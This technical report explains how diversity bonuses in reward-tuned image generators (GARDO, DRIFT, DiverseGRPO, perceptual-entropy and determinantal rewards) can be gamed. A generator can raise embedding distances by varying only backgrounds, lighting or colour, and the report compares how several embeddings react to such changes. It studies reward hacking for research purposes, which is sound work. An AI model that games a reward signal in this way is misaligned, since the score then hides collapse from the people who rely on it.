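# Superficial variation as a way of gaming diversity bonuses in reward-tuned image generators

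## What is a diversity bonus, and what counts as gaming one?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces pictures from a written prompt. After its main training, developers often tune it further to raise a score, such as a prediction of which picture people would prefer. This tuning is well known to make the pictures for any one prompt look alike. A diversity bonus is meant to counter this by giving an image extra training reward for differing from the other images made for the same prompt. A computer has to calculate that difference, and a generator games the bonus when it increases the calculated difference by changing only the colours, lighting or background around the same subject.

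### From noise to a picture

Most of the generators in this literature are diffusion models or flow models, both of which generate images from noise. During a diffusion model's training, a fixed procedure adds random noise to pictures step by step until no picture remains, and the network learns to undo each step. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over a few dozen steps, with the prompt as a guide. Training a flow model involves drawing a straight line from a sample of noise to a real picture, picking a point on the line, and teaching the network to predict the line's direction from there. The model then generates an image by following the predicted directions from fresh noise.

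An image generator given the prompt "a photo of a dog" eight times produces eight different images because the random noise differs each time. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the early denoising steps determine the broad kind of image, while the late steps add fine detail. Two images can therefore share a layout but differ in fine detail.

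### Scoring a group

Reward tuning scores finished pictures and adjusts the image generator so that high-scoring ones become more likely. The main score is the task reward. Two common task rewards, PickScore and HPSv2, are networks trained on people's choices between two images for the same prompt. Other task rewards check one specific thing, such as whether text-recognition software can read the words the prompt asked for. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes such scores as imperfect proxies for human judgment, which is why a model can raise them without making better pictures.

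In the method that most of this work builds on, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an image competes only with its siblings. For each prompt the generator makes a group of images: eight or 24, depending on the model, in the experiments of Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*. Each image then gets an advantage:

advantage = (image's reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

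A positive advantage makes the steps that led to the image more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. Suppose six of eight dog pictures score 0.80, one scores 0.82 and one 0.78. The mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are 0 for the six, +2 for the best and −2 for the worst. The advantages would be the same if the two outliers had scored 1.00 and 0.60, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the absolute size of the differences. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) consider this dangerous in *GARDO*, because reward models often give nearly equal scores to similar images and the division then magnifies meaningless differences. When they dropped that division from a run that rewarded legible text, the text score barely changed (0.92 against 0.93), and the images for a prompt stayed somewhat further apart.

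### Why tuning narrows the output

If the score is all that counts, the best possible generator makes only the highest-scoring image for each prompt, because any other image would lower the average. Jena and colleagues prove this and conclude that the loss of variety comes from maximising expected reward and would occur even with a flawless reward model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same explanation for reinforcement learning in general.

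Developers usually add a brake. They subtract a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the tuned generator's output distribution has moved from that of the base generator. The distribution that maximises reward minus penalty has an exact form:

p*(x) = p_base(x) × exp(r(x) / β) / Z

Here p_base(x) is the probability of image x under the base generator, r(x) is its reward, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Physicists call this a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes, and β acts as the temperature. Suppose the base generator makes two images equally often, and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 1, the higher-reward image appears about 1.1 times as often as the other. At β = 0.1 the ratio is 2.7, and at β = 0.01 it is roughly 22,000. As β approaches zero, all the probability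 goes to the image with the highest reward, if there is only one.

Tied rewards should lessen this effect. Under a pass-or-fail reward, many images share the top score, and the formula would keep all of them in their original proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training can still collapse, because a real network cannot match the ideal distribution exactly, and among the distributions it can reach, a small β favours a higher pass rate no matter how much variety is lost. This is a qualitative prediction from theory, not a measurement on image generators.

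The penalty also weakens as tuning continues. Training computes it on the images the generator currently makes, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, no signal is left to bring back a kind of image once it has stopped appearing. Which kinds of image survive depends on the reward model. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, a survey by Liu, He and Li (2026), reward models tend to give higher scores to certain styles, compositions and colour schemes, and repeated tuning pulls the output towards those.

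Experimental results match the algebra. He and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a benchmark that checks features such as object counts and spatial relations. Without the KL penalty, the score rose from 0.63 to 0.94, while the average distance between images for the same prompt fell from 21.8 to 15.9. With β = 0.01, the distance held at 21.7, but the score reached only 0.81 after the same number of steps. Jena and colleagues show a loss of diversity that is visible without a metric. When they asked a model tuned on PickScore for an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, it returned six attractive pictures that lacked the base model's variation in pose and background. From here on, "collapse" means this loss of variation among images for the same prompt. *PAST* (2026), a paper on diffusion sampling, still describes reward hacking in tuned generators, including lost diversity,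 as an unresolved problem.

### What the bonus adds

A diversity bonus rewards variety directly, whereas the KL penalty preserves it only by holding the generator near its starting point. A second network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that images that differ more have embeddings that are farther apart. An image far from the rest of its group gets a higher reward or a larger advantage than the task alone would give it. Liu and colleagues' method, DRIFT, computes one advantage from the task reward and another from the image's average distance to the others in its group, then adds the two with a weight on the second. Other methods combine task reward and distance differently.

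A picture's diversity bonus depends on the pictures it is grouped with. The same picture of a dachshund scores high among seven retrievers but low among seven other dachshunds.

In DRIFT's tests on Stable Diffusion v1.5, tuned with PickScore, the average embedding distance between pictures for one prompt was 0.75 in the base model, 0.38 after plain GRPO and 0.57 after DRIFT. DRIFT has two other components besides the bonus, but the bonus alone still raised this distance by about 50 per cent over plain GRPO. Because the bonus rewards this same distance, successful optimisation should raise it, and the increase does not show how the pictures came to differ.

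*Training Diffusion Models Towards Diverse Image Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, CVPR 2024) describes an early case of training on a diversity reward. The reward measured how well a small set of generated images matched a reference set that the researchers had picked for its variety, and credited each image with how much the set's score would fall without it. To get headshots with and without glasses, the researchers supplied 25 photographs of each. This design requires someone to provide examples of the variety they want. A bonus for distance between the generated images is easier to use because it needs no such examples, but the embedding then determines which differences count as variety.

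### Eight dogs

An image generator might produce either of two groups of eight pictures for the prompt "a photo of a dog". In the first group, the same golden retriever sits facing the camera in every picture, but the background changes from a beach to snow, a lawn, a brick wall and so on, and some of the pictures are in evening light. The second group has a greyhound running, seen from the side, a dachshund asleep, seen from above, a terrier's face filling the frame, and five more pictures that differ from one another as much as these do.

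The retriever group has surface variation: the colour, lighting, background, texture or style changes, while the rendering of the subject, its pose and the composition stay the same. The mixed group has structural variation, meaning the images differ in the subject's identity or kind, its pose, the viewpoint or the composition. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because a black coat in place of a golden one is a change of colour but may also indicate a different breed.

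Researchers who build these bonuses draw a similar line. Liu and colleagues, who used 45 common animals as subjects in their Stable Diffusion v1.5 runs, distinguish "superficial texture or color changes" from structural and compositional variation, and credit their own method with the second kind. Yet they describe collapsed models as repeating "breeds, poses, and background compositions", so a change of setting can count as recovered variety. Miao and colleagues likewise give "diverse backgrounds" as an example of the visual diversity their tuning achieved.

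Whether a kind of variation matters depends on what the pictures are for. Someone choosing a dog for a children's book gains little from eight backdrops behind one retriever, while someone collecting images to train a dog detector that must work indoors and out may need exactly those backdrops. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) base their method on this dependence in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*. They hold that a claim about diversity must name both a concept and an attribute of it, and that the relevant attributes "must be tailored for a given use case". Their list pairs "apple" with colour, "coffee cup" with material, "chair" with style and "tree" with species. For "an image of a house" they expect variation in architectural style and background. Variation in colour, material, style or background would be superficial for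 the dog portrait, but each of these attributes matters for some other prompt.

The same paper gives a way to define "the variety the designer wanted" exactly. Given a list of the attributes that matter for the concept and the values each can take, a set of images is perfectly diverse if every value of every attribute appears in at least one image. No finite set can cover every way in which pictures can differ, so Albuquerque and colleagues use a short list of salient attributes. For the dog portrait, the list might be breed, pose and viewpoint. The retriever group then covers only one value of each, however many backdrops it has.

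### When a rising bonus counts as gaming

Gaming a diversity bonus is a rise in the bonus without a rise in the variety that the designer wanted, while the pictures remain sound and on prompt. The word implies no intent. The update makes high-advantage images more probable, and if a retriever on an unusual beach is as far from its siblings in the embedding as a greyhound would be, the two get the same push from the bonus. (Whether any embedding does place them at similar distances is an empirical matter, and no choice of similarity measure is neutral about it.)

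A rise in the distance score should be measured against the same training run without the bonus. Tuned models usually end up less varied than the base model with or without a bonus, as DRIFT's fall from 0.75 to 0.57 illustrates, so a comparison with the base model would hide most of the bonus's effect. If the run with the bonus has a higher distance score but no more breeds, poses or viewpoints than the run without it, the bonus has been gamed.

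Gaming a diversity bonus is a weaker condition than reward hacking as usually defined. He and colleagues call a proxy reward hackable when some generator that is optimal for the proxy does worse on the true objective than the reference model. A generator can game a diversity bonus without doing worse. If the designer wanted more kinds of dog and the generator shows the same kind in new settings, the result may even be a slight improvement.

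When a generator collapses without gaming the bonus, the retriever sits on the same lawn in all eight images. The distances between the images are small, so the bonus is small too, and anyone watching the diversity score can see the failure. Gaming raises that score, so it no longer reveals the collapse.

Broken or off-prompt images can also earn the bonus. A smear of noise, a two-headed dog or a cat differs greatly from seven ordinary dogs. Liu et al. warn that noisy or low-quality outputs can produce exaggerated diversity signals, so they cap the bonus. He et al. apply the bonus only to images whose task advantage is already positive. Such safeguards don't work against the retriever pictures, because each one is a good photograph of a dog.

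The filters also don't reliably catch broken images. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with visible artifacts such as distorted objects, and checked which image each reward model scored higher. HPS, a widely used preference model, scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, little better than chance. A high task reward is therefore weak evidence that a high diversity score comes from intact images, and someone has to look at the images to tell which failure has occurred.

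## How do the bonuses in use pay for surface changes?

Each of the five bonuses in this section measures change in an embedding, so a new background earns credit if it moves the picture's embedding. The bonuses differ in how much credit they give for this and in their safeguards. The safeguards mostly limit credit for broken or off-prompt pictures, or keep one reward from dominating the other, so they don't exclude the retriever pictures, which are well formed and match the prompt. This conclusion is based on the published formulas, which show what a generator could gain from surface changes. Training runs are needed to show whether generators actually make them.

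### GARDO: distance to the nearest neighbour

He and colleagues pass every image in a group through DINOv3, a general-purpose image encoder, and find its most similar sibling. The image's diversity score is the cosine distance to that sibling:

d_i = the smallest value of 1 − cos(e_i, e_j) over all siblings j

Here e_i is the embedding of image i. The distance is 0 when two embeddings point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The score then multiplies the image's advantage A_i, but only if that advantage is positive:

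new advantage = d_i × A_i if A_i > 0, otherwise A_i

He and colleagues multiply rather than add so that they don't have to balance two rewards on different scales. They restrict the multiplication to positive advantages so that a below-average picture gains nothing by being strange.

Suppose two retriever pictures both have a task advantage of +1. One shows the dog on a lawn, at distance 0.02 from a near-duplicate, and the other shows it on a beach, at distance 0.15 from its nearest neighbour. All distances in the worked examples here are invented. The new advantages are 0.02 and 0.15, so the beach picture is reinforced 7.5 times as strongly. The gate doesn't affect either picture, because both are above average. An exact duplicate gets no positive reinforcement, however good it is.

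The nearest-neighbour rule can also discourage structural variation, because a new kind of picture gets full credit only if it appears once in the group. If a group contains two greyhounds in almost the same pose, each is the other's nearest neighbour, and both get almost no bonus even though they are the only greyhounds there. The retriever on the beach gets a larger bonus than either.

GARDO's second safeguard applies the KL penalty only to suspicious images, about a tenth of each batch. An image is suspicious if it ranks much higher under the task reward than under two other reward models. This targets images that one model overrates. A good image of a retriever in a new setting should rank similarly under all three, so it would usually not be penalized.

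To illustrate the bonus, He and colleagues trained a small network on a mixture of Gaussian clusters, several of which carried a high reward. The bonus recovered all the high-reward clusters, including one that had a tenth of the others' density under the base model, which is good evidence that the formula can bring back a rare mode. But in this toy problem, points that are far apart belong to different clusters by construction, so the test could not show whether an image generator would earn the bonus by varying backgrounds.

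### DRIFT: average distance to the whole group

Liu and colleagues score an image by its average squared distance to all its siblings:

d_i = average of ‖e_i − e_j‖² over the other G − 1 images

G is the group size, and the embedding comes from DreamSim, which combines three image encoders and trains them further on people's judgments of similarity. This embedding is preferred to the generator's compressed representation, which may miss differences in meaning.

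If changing the background and changing the pose move an image's embedding in perpendicular directions, the squared distance it moves is the sum of a background part and a pose part. The generator can therefore increase that distance by varying only the background.

DRIFT's main safeguard caps the score at 1.0. The average distance in the untuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 is about 0.75, so the cap affects only pictures well beyond the base model's typical spread. It is unlikely to affect a retriever in evening light. If it affects any intact picture, that picture is more likely to be the one greyhound.

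The other safeguard strengthens the incentive for surface changes. DRIFT computes the diversity advantage separately from the task advantage, to keep the balance steady when the task reward changes scale during training, and gives it a weight of 0.5 in the v1.5 runs. But the normalisation discards the absolute size of the diversity differences, just as it does for task rewards. If seven pictures in a group of eight have equal diversity scores and one scores higher, the higher-scoring picture gets a diversity advantage of √7, about +2.65, and the rest get −0.38 each. These values are the same whether that picture shows another breed or only slightly warmer light. In a badly collapsed group, where only small surface differences remain, the picture with the most unusual light gets as large an advantage as a new breed would have.

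DRIFT also filters images before calculating the bonus. For each prompt, the generator makes 16 candidates, and the method trains on the eight that lie closest together in DreamSim distance, with the aim of dropping outliers in reward. If 15 candidates showed similar retrievers and one showed a greyhound, the greyhound would usually be dropped, leaving only differences among retrievers to reward. This follows from the selection rule, but it may not dominate in practice. In a comparison at equal generation compute, the filter raised average DreamSim distance from 0.47 to 0.58, though that figure doesn't show what kind of difference grew.

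### Does the shaping theorem protect the task reward?

Liu and colleagues recognise that adding a diversity reward can change which generator counts as best. They argue that DRIFT avoids this because its bonus is a form of potential-based reward shaping, and they state a theorem that the best generator is the same with or without the bonus. If the theorem held, the bonus might still steer training, but neither surface changes nor any others would gain anything at the optimum.

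Potential-based shaping assigns each state a number, its potential Φ. In DRIFT a state is a partly denoised image and Φ is its diversity. Each step then earns an extra reward equal to the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one:

extra reward = γ Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The discount factor γ is at most 1. Over a whole episode of T steps, with each step's reward discounted in turn, the intermediate terms cancel:

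total extra reward = γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The starting term is the same whatever the generator does next, so it can't affect which behaviour is best, but the last term can. In a task that goes on forever with γ below 1, the last term shrinks to zero. In a task that ends, discounting doesn't remove it. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whatever remains at the end must not depend on the actions taken, and the standard way to ensure this is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero.

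*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025), which Liu and colleagues cite in support of their scheme, also requires zero potential in all terminal states, because a leftover potential biases the total reward and could change the best policy. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), which covers exploration bonuses, likewise describes a potential that becomes zero at the last step of an episode. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately keeps nonzero terminal potentials, giving up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same in exchange for faster learning.

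DRIFT's denoising runs for 50 steps on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and then stops, so the condition applies. Liu and colleagues set the diversity of the starting noise to zero, which makes the total bonus γ^T times the diversity of the finished image. They present this as a convenience, since nobody has to measure diversity on half-denoised images. But the theorem requires this remaining term to be zero. It doesn't require a zero for the starting noise, and setting the finished image's diversity to zero as well would cancel the whole bonus.

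A diversity bonus can change which picture has the highest total reward. For example, picture P has a task reward of 0.80 and a diversity of 0.10, and picture Q has 0.78 and 0.30. P scores higher on task reward alone, but with γ = 1 and a weight of 0.5 on diversity, P totals 0.85 and Q totals 0.93.

The proof in the paper's appendix goes wrong at the same place. It starts from the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of acting in a state as the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. It then subtracts the weighted diversity from the value of every state, including finished images. A finished image has no further rewards, so its remaining value is zero with or without the bonus. The subtraction makes that value negative, as if training deducted the diversity once the image was complete, which DRIFT does not do. A second gap is that the theorem assumes diversity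 depends only on an image's own state, whereas DRIFT's diversity depends on seven or more siblings.

If the theorem did hold, the bonus would be of little use against collapse, because without a KL penalty the unchanged optimum would still be the single top-scoring image. Liu and colleagues caution that a model may over-exploit the bonus "at the expense of the primary objective", and they find that too large a weight on diversity slows the gain in task reward. Both points are consistent with a bonus that moves the optimum, though neither alone refutes the theorem, which concerns the end of training and not the route there. DRIFT's bonus is best understood as an ordinary second objective that rewards a new background at the end of training as well as at the start.

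### DiverseGRPO: membership of a small cluster

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, sort the group into clusters and favour images in the small ones. They take the DreamSim distance d_ij between every two images and turn it into a similarity, exp(−d_ij² / 2σ²), where σ controls how fast similarity fades with distance. Spectral clustering treats these similarities as the strengths of links in a network and uses eigenvectors of the rescaled similarity matrix to cut the network into k clusters. An image in a cluster of n_k images, out of N in total, gets the bonus

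E = √(N / n_k)

and its full reward is the task reward plus 0.7 × E. The square root is there for stability. In a group of eight split seven to one, the lone image gets 2.65 times the bonus of the others, and without the root it would get seven times as much.

The paper's description of the method doesn't give a value for k or a rule for choosing it, and the bonus's effect on a collapsed group depends on that choice. If k is fixed at two or more, the algorithm returns that many clusters even when all eight images are nearly identical, dividing them by whatever differences remain. Once all the distances are small compared with σ, shrinking them tenfold leaves the eigenvectors, and hence the clusters, almost unchanged. If the method instead chose k from the data, it could treat a collapsed group as one cluster. Every image would then get a bonus of 1, and subtracting the group mean would cancel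 it.

With k fixed at two, seven images of a retriever at noon each receive a weighted bonus of 0.75, and one at sunset receives 1.98, a gap of 1.23. DiverseGRPO reports average PickScores of about 0.88, and the tuned models it compares differ by less than 0.01. If the training rewards are on the same scale, cluster size would affect which image gets the higher advantage more than the task reward would. DiverseGRPO has no gate like GARDO's, so the sunset image would get the higher advantage even if it were slightly worse than the noon images, and so would a broken image that formed its own cluster.

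Liu, Huang and colleagues explain collapse with an equation from evolutionary theory. Let w_k be the share of images belonging to visual mode k and r_k that mode's average reward:

rate of change of w_k = w_k × (r_k − average reward over all images)

Without the bonus, modes with below-average rewards shrink until only the best one remains. Because n_k / N estimates w_k, the bonus adds about 0.7 / √w_k to a mode's reward, which favours rarer modes. Two modes whose task rewards differ by 0.05 would then settle at roughly 52.5 and 47.5 per cent instead of 100 and 0. This is a strong correction, but it applies to any clusters, whether they separate retrievers from greyhounds or retrievers at noon from retrievers at sunset. The paper gives "composition, lighting, or style" as examples of modes, so a split by lighting is partly what its designers intended.

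The other half of DiverseGRPO has more to do with structure. Liu, Huang and colleagues generated images that shared their first few denoising steps and then diverged. The more steps the images shared, the more similar they were, and the first third of the steps accounted for about 66 per cent of the total change in diversity. The usual KL penalty is weakest in those steps because it divides the gap between the tuned and base predictions by the variance of the noise added at each step, which is largest early on. DiverseGRPO therefore replaces the penalty with half the squared gap, undivided, for the first four steps and drops the constraint after that.

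The constraint keeps the early predictions close to the base generator's, which preserves its variety in pose and layout to the extent that early steps fix them. It doesn't make the cluster bonus more selective. In the Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium runs, training uses ten steps and six of them are unconstrained, so changes to texture or fine colour in those six can still earn the bonus. The 66 per cent is also a share of DreamSim distance, not a count of poses. Early steps may well settle overall brightness and palette too, in which case the constraint also preserves some surface variation.

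GARDO starts every image in a training group from identical noise, so the images can differ only through the noise added during denoising. Going by the same measurement, this may leave fewer structural differences for its bonus to reward, although the early additions of noise are large and the size of the effect is unknown.

### Perceptual entropy: movement in the reward model's features

In reinforcement learning, a common remedy for narrowing behaviour is to reward entropy, the spread of a policy's random choices. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* why this has no effect in a flow model. At each step, the network predicts a mean and the sampler adds noise of a size fixed in advance by the schedule. Tuning changes only the mean, so the entropy of each step stays constant even as the finished pictures become more alike.

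Their substitute measures the effect of the noise in an embedding. It takes the noisy picture x after a step and the mean m that the generator predicted before the noise went in. A decoder turns both into pixels, and an image encoder turns the pixels into features φ(x) and φ(m). Apart from a constant, the reward for that step is

‖φ(x) − φ(m)‖² / (2 × variance of the noise added at that step)

The version called Perc-EC averages this over the steps, multiplies it by a weight between 0.03 and 0.10, and adds it to the task reward.

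The formula rewards movement away from the generator's own prediction and doesn't compare siblings, so it is a stand-in for a diversity bonus as this report defines one. Tan and colleagues connect it to variety through an approximation. If the encoder's average output is close to its output for the average input, the reward tracks how widely the features scatter from a given starting point. More scatter at each step should make siblings end up further apart.

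The noise is fixed, so the generator can raise its reward only by steering towards pictures whose features react more strongly to that noise. For small noise, the expected reward is half the sum of the squared sensitivities of the features to each coordinate of the noisy picture. This sum includes sensitivity to both texture and pose. Dividing by the variance also makes the small late steps, which mostly add detail, count as much as the large early ones. The generator therefore seems able to raise its reward through texture, though how much depends on the encoder.

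When the task reward is PickScore, Tan and colleagues take the features from PickScore's own image encoder by default. This adds about 1 per cent to the time of a training iteration, compared with 3 per cent for a separate DINO encoder, but it ties the diversity measure to the features behind the task score. Images earn the bonus only for differences that those features represent, even if the differences have no effect on the preference score. A change from lawn to beach could easily be of this kind. Sharing the encoder also means that an artifact that the encoder represents wrongly can distort both rewards together. Tan and colleagues also test DINO features, which avoid the shared encoder.

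A second version, Perc-VC, subtracts the corresponding change in the generator's compressed representation, before decoding. A step is then rewarded only to the extent that it changes the encoder's features more than it changes that representation. This is a reasonable defence against changes that barely affect the features. The paper's example of an unimportant change is a slight change in eye size in a portrait. The defence doesn't cover a new background that clearly changes the features, and for some prompts it shouldn't, because the paper lists background, lighting and furnishing style among the variation worth preserving.

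### Determinantal rewards: the volume of a set

A determinantal reward scores a set of images by the volume that their embeddings span. It uses a matrix L of pairwise similarities, such as cosine similarities. The determinant of L is the squared volume of the shape whose edges are the embeddings. This volume is larger when the embeddings differ more, and it is zero if any two are identical.

Kazimi, Dunlop and Yanardag (2025), in *Diverse Video Generation with Determinantal Point Process-Guided Policy Optimization*, apply this idea to video. They define the diversity of a set as

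log det(L + I)

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It keeps the determinant above zero. A new item earns the amount by which it raises this quantity when it joins a reference set of varied examples, so the second close-up in a set earns less than the first.

The trained policy is a language model that rewrites the user's prompt, and the volume is computed from embeddings of the rewritten text, not from video frames. The video generator is unchanged. The method therefore offers no direct evidence about an image generator trained on a volume bonus, but it does show how such a bonus would treat surface changes. "At sunset" and "in the snow" change a prompt's embedding, as do "seen from above" and "a greyhound", and the volume calculation doesn't distinguish between these kinds of change.

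The safeguard is a relevance term with the same weight as the diversity term. It multiplies the new prompt's similarity to the user's prompt by its similarity to each reference example, and averages the results. It penalises unrelated prompts but not trivial rewordings, though Kazimi and colleagues want it to penalise both. A trivial rewording is very similar to the original and usually similar to the references too, so it scores well on relevance, and only the volume term can penalise it. The relevance term doesn't discourage a change of backdrop either, since a dog on a beach is still on topic.

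The reference set is a more promising defence. If it already contained many backdrops behind one dog, another backdrop might add little volume, while a new pose could add more. This would work only if the embedding represents most backdrop changes along a few shared directions. Someone would also have to supply examples of the variation that the bonus should not reward.

The identity matrix also reduces the bonus for slight changes between nearly identical images. Without it, the volume of two images with similarity s is √(1 − s²), and the log-determinant is log(1 − s²). Doubling a tiny distance (1 − s), from 0.01 to 0.02, then raises the score by 0.69, while doubling a large one, from 0.30 to 0.60, raises it by only 0.50. A slight change of tint in a nearly collapsed group would therefore raise the score more than a substantial change of composition in a varied group. With the identity matrix,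 the gains are 0.007 and 0.09, so the large change raises the score about fourteen times as much.

*Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) applies a log-determinant directly to images by adjusting the starting noise at sampling time, without training. In its analysis, the push between images is strongest when the batch is most collapsed and relaxes once diversity returns. That is desirable if the push makes the images differ in composition. If the log-determinant were used as a training reward, the reward would rise most steeply when the images are near-copies, which is when the easiest difference to add may be superficial.

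### Three sets of eight, scored four ways

The choice of formula can decide which of two sets looks more diverse. In an example with invented distances, Set A has eight pictures of one subject in one composition. They differ only on the surface, and every pair is at cosine distance 0.15. Set B has two compositions at distance 0.30 from each other, with four identical copies of each. Set C has the same two compositions, but the four versions of each differ on the surface by 0.15.

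One of the scores is the Vendi Score, which researchers often use to evaluate tuned generators. It starts from the matrix of similarities, here 1 minus the distance. Dividing the matrix's eigenvalues by their sum gives shares p_1, p_2 and so on, and the score is

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

The score for eight pictures ranges from 1 if they are identical to 8 if they have no similarity. In set A, one share is 0.869 and the other seven are 0.019 each, so the set scores 1.90. Set B has only two non-zero shares, 0.85 and 0.15, so it scores 1.53.

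| Score | Set A: surface only | Set B: two compositions, copies | Set C: two compositions, surface varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.150 | 0.171 | 0.236 |
| Distance to nearest neighbour | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Vendi Score | 1.90 | 1.53 | 2.35 |
| log det(L + I) | 3.05 | 2.84 | 3.39 |

The mean distance is higher for set B, which has two compositions, than for set A, which varies only on the surface. The nearest-neighbour distance, the Vendi Score and the log-determinant are all higher for set A. The margins depend on the chosen distances. The Vendi Score would be higher for set B only if its two compositions were more than about 0.69 apart, which is over four times the surface distance in set A. The nearest-neighbour distance would still be higher for set A at any separation, because every picture in set B has an exact copy.

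A designer might reasonably prefer set A too, since set B contains only two distinct pictures. Set C is a fairer test of whether the scores reward differences in composition. Three of the scores rise when the second composition is added to the surface changes, so they do reward such differences, though a set can score well without them. The nearest-neighbour distance stays at 0.15.

These differences affect training only through the advantages. Within each of the three sets, every picture has the same average distance to its siblings, so DRIFT's diversity advantage is zero and the bonus neither favours nor discourages any picture. GARDO, which doesn't subtract a group mean from its diversity score, would multiply the positive advantages by 0.15 in sets A and C and by zero in set B. A generator that already makes set A would therefore not get a larger multiplier from GARDO by adding the second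 composition.

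## Which surface changes do image embeddings register?

The examples above assumed that a surface change moves a picture's embedding by a cosine distance of 0.15, but the actual distance depends on the network that produces the embedding. In published tests, LPIPS, CLIP, DINOv2 and DreamSim all respond to some changes of colour, background or texture, and in one test the object's shape had almost no effect once its texture changed.

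Most of these tests report a decision, such as which of two images lies closer to a third, and few report the distance itself. A decision shows whether one kind of change can outweigh another, but not how large a diversity bonus would be. None of the tests involves a generator trained on a diversity bonus, so any conclusion about such training is an inference.

A single distance also combines every kind of difference into one number. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) notes that it is unclear which of two cows looks more like a third until someone names an aspect to compare, such as colour, pose or background. *T-DIG* (2026) therefore calls Vendi Scores based on DINOv2 or DreamSim measures of "axis-agnostic spread".

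### How each network learns what counts as different

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) passes two images through a convolutional network, which scans them with small filters. It compares the resulting features position by position and, as *CLPIPS* (2026) describes, averages the differences over positions and layers. Its developers tuned it on human judgments of 64-by-64-pixel patches with distortions such as blur and noise. A change should therefore count roughly in proportion to the area it covers, whether it falls on the subject or the background.

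Inception is a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Its features underlie the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Training on category labels does not reward the network for preserving differences between two retrievers in the same category. *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025), a survey, contrasts this with DINO, whose training does not ignore differences within a class. FID also pools images from many prompts, which limits its use here. *ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues, 2025) evaluates reward-tuned generators with both FID and DINO distance, and notes that FID is insensitive to variation within a prompt.

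CLIP, which has an open-source version called OpenCLIP, learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions. Its training pulls each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. This encourages the embedding to retain whatever captions mention, including colours, settings and artistic styles. According to *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025), CLIP's training also alters the images very little, so the network isn't taught to treat a recoloured picture as the same picture.

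DINO is trained without labels or captions. A student network learns to match a teacher network's output when the two receive different crops of the same picture, with random flips, colour changes and blur. This should make the features less sensitive to modest colour shifts. It should not reduce their sensitivity to the background as much, because two crops of a photograph often share the same background. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) reports that the original DINO was trained on ImageNet and DINOv2 on 142 million curated images. DINOv3 keeps the teacher and student networks.

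DreamSim's three encoders are DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, used Stable Diffusion to make sets of three images from one short prompt and asked people which of two variants looked more like the reference. They kept the 20,019 sets on which every vote agreed, joined the three embeddings, and fine-tuned the combination to reproduce the votes. On held-out sets it agreed with people 96.2 per cent of the time, compared with 90.8 per cent before fine-tuning and 70.7 per cent for LPIPS. The study looked for instinctive judgments, and nobody told the voters to disregard colour or background. (Agreement on pairs is also different from agreement on the variety of a whole set, which, as Albuquerque and colleagues note, most studies of diversity metrics never checked against people.)

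A simpler option would be to use the generator's own latents, the compressed numbers that an autoencoder (a network trained to shrink a picture and rebuild it) produces from the image. Tan and colleagues argue that latents mostly carry low-level features, so the slight change of eye size in their portrait example shifts the latents while the meaning stays nearly the same. They offer this as an illustration and don't report a measured shift. They did measure the opposite failure, in which latents don't reflect a loss of diversity. As reward tuning proceeded, the variance in the latents stayed almost constant while the spread in the reward model's features fell. The tests below show that the features Tan and colleagues prefer also react to changes that don't affect the subject or its pose.

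### Shape against texture

Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025), in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, ran the clearest controlled test. They cut irregular shapes out of natural images and built puzzles, each with a reference panel and three candidate panels, one of which contained the reference shape. They then changed the colours or textures and checked whether the matching candidate's embedding was the closest to the reference panel's. Each condition had 500 puzzles, and guessing would score 0.33.

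| What changed between the matching panels | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation only, in black and white | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Plain colours of shape and background | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Texture of the background only | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Textures of both shape and background | 0.42 | 0.48 |

A match fails when the surface change moves the embedding further than a different shape would. Plain recolouring almost never did this. When both shape and background had new textures, matching by embedding distance picked the right shape only slightly more often than chance. The embeddings still contained shape information, but texture affected the raw distance more. A small network trained to extract shape from the same embeddings raised the scores to 0.65 and 0.73.

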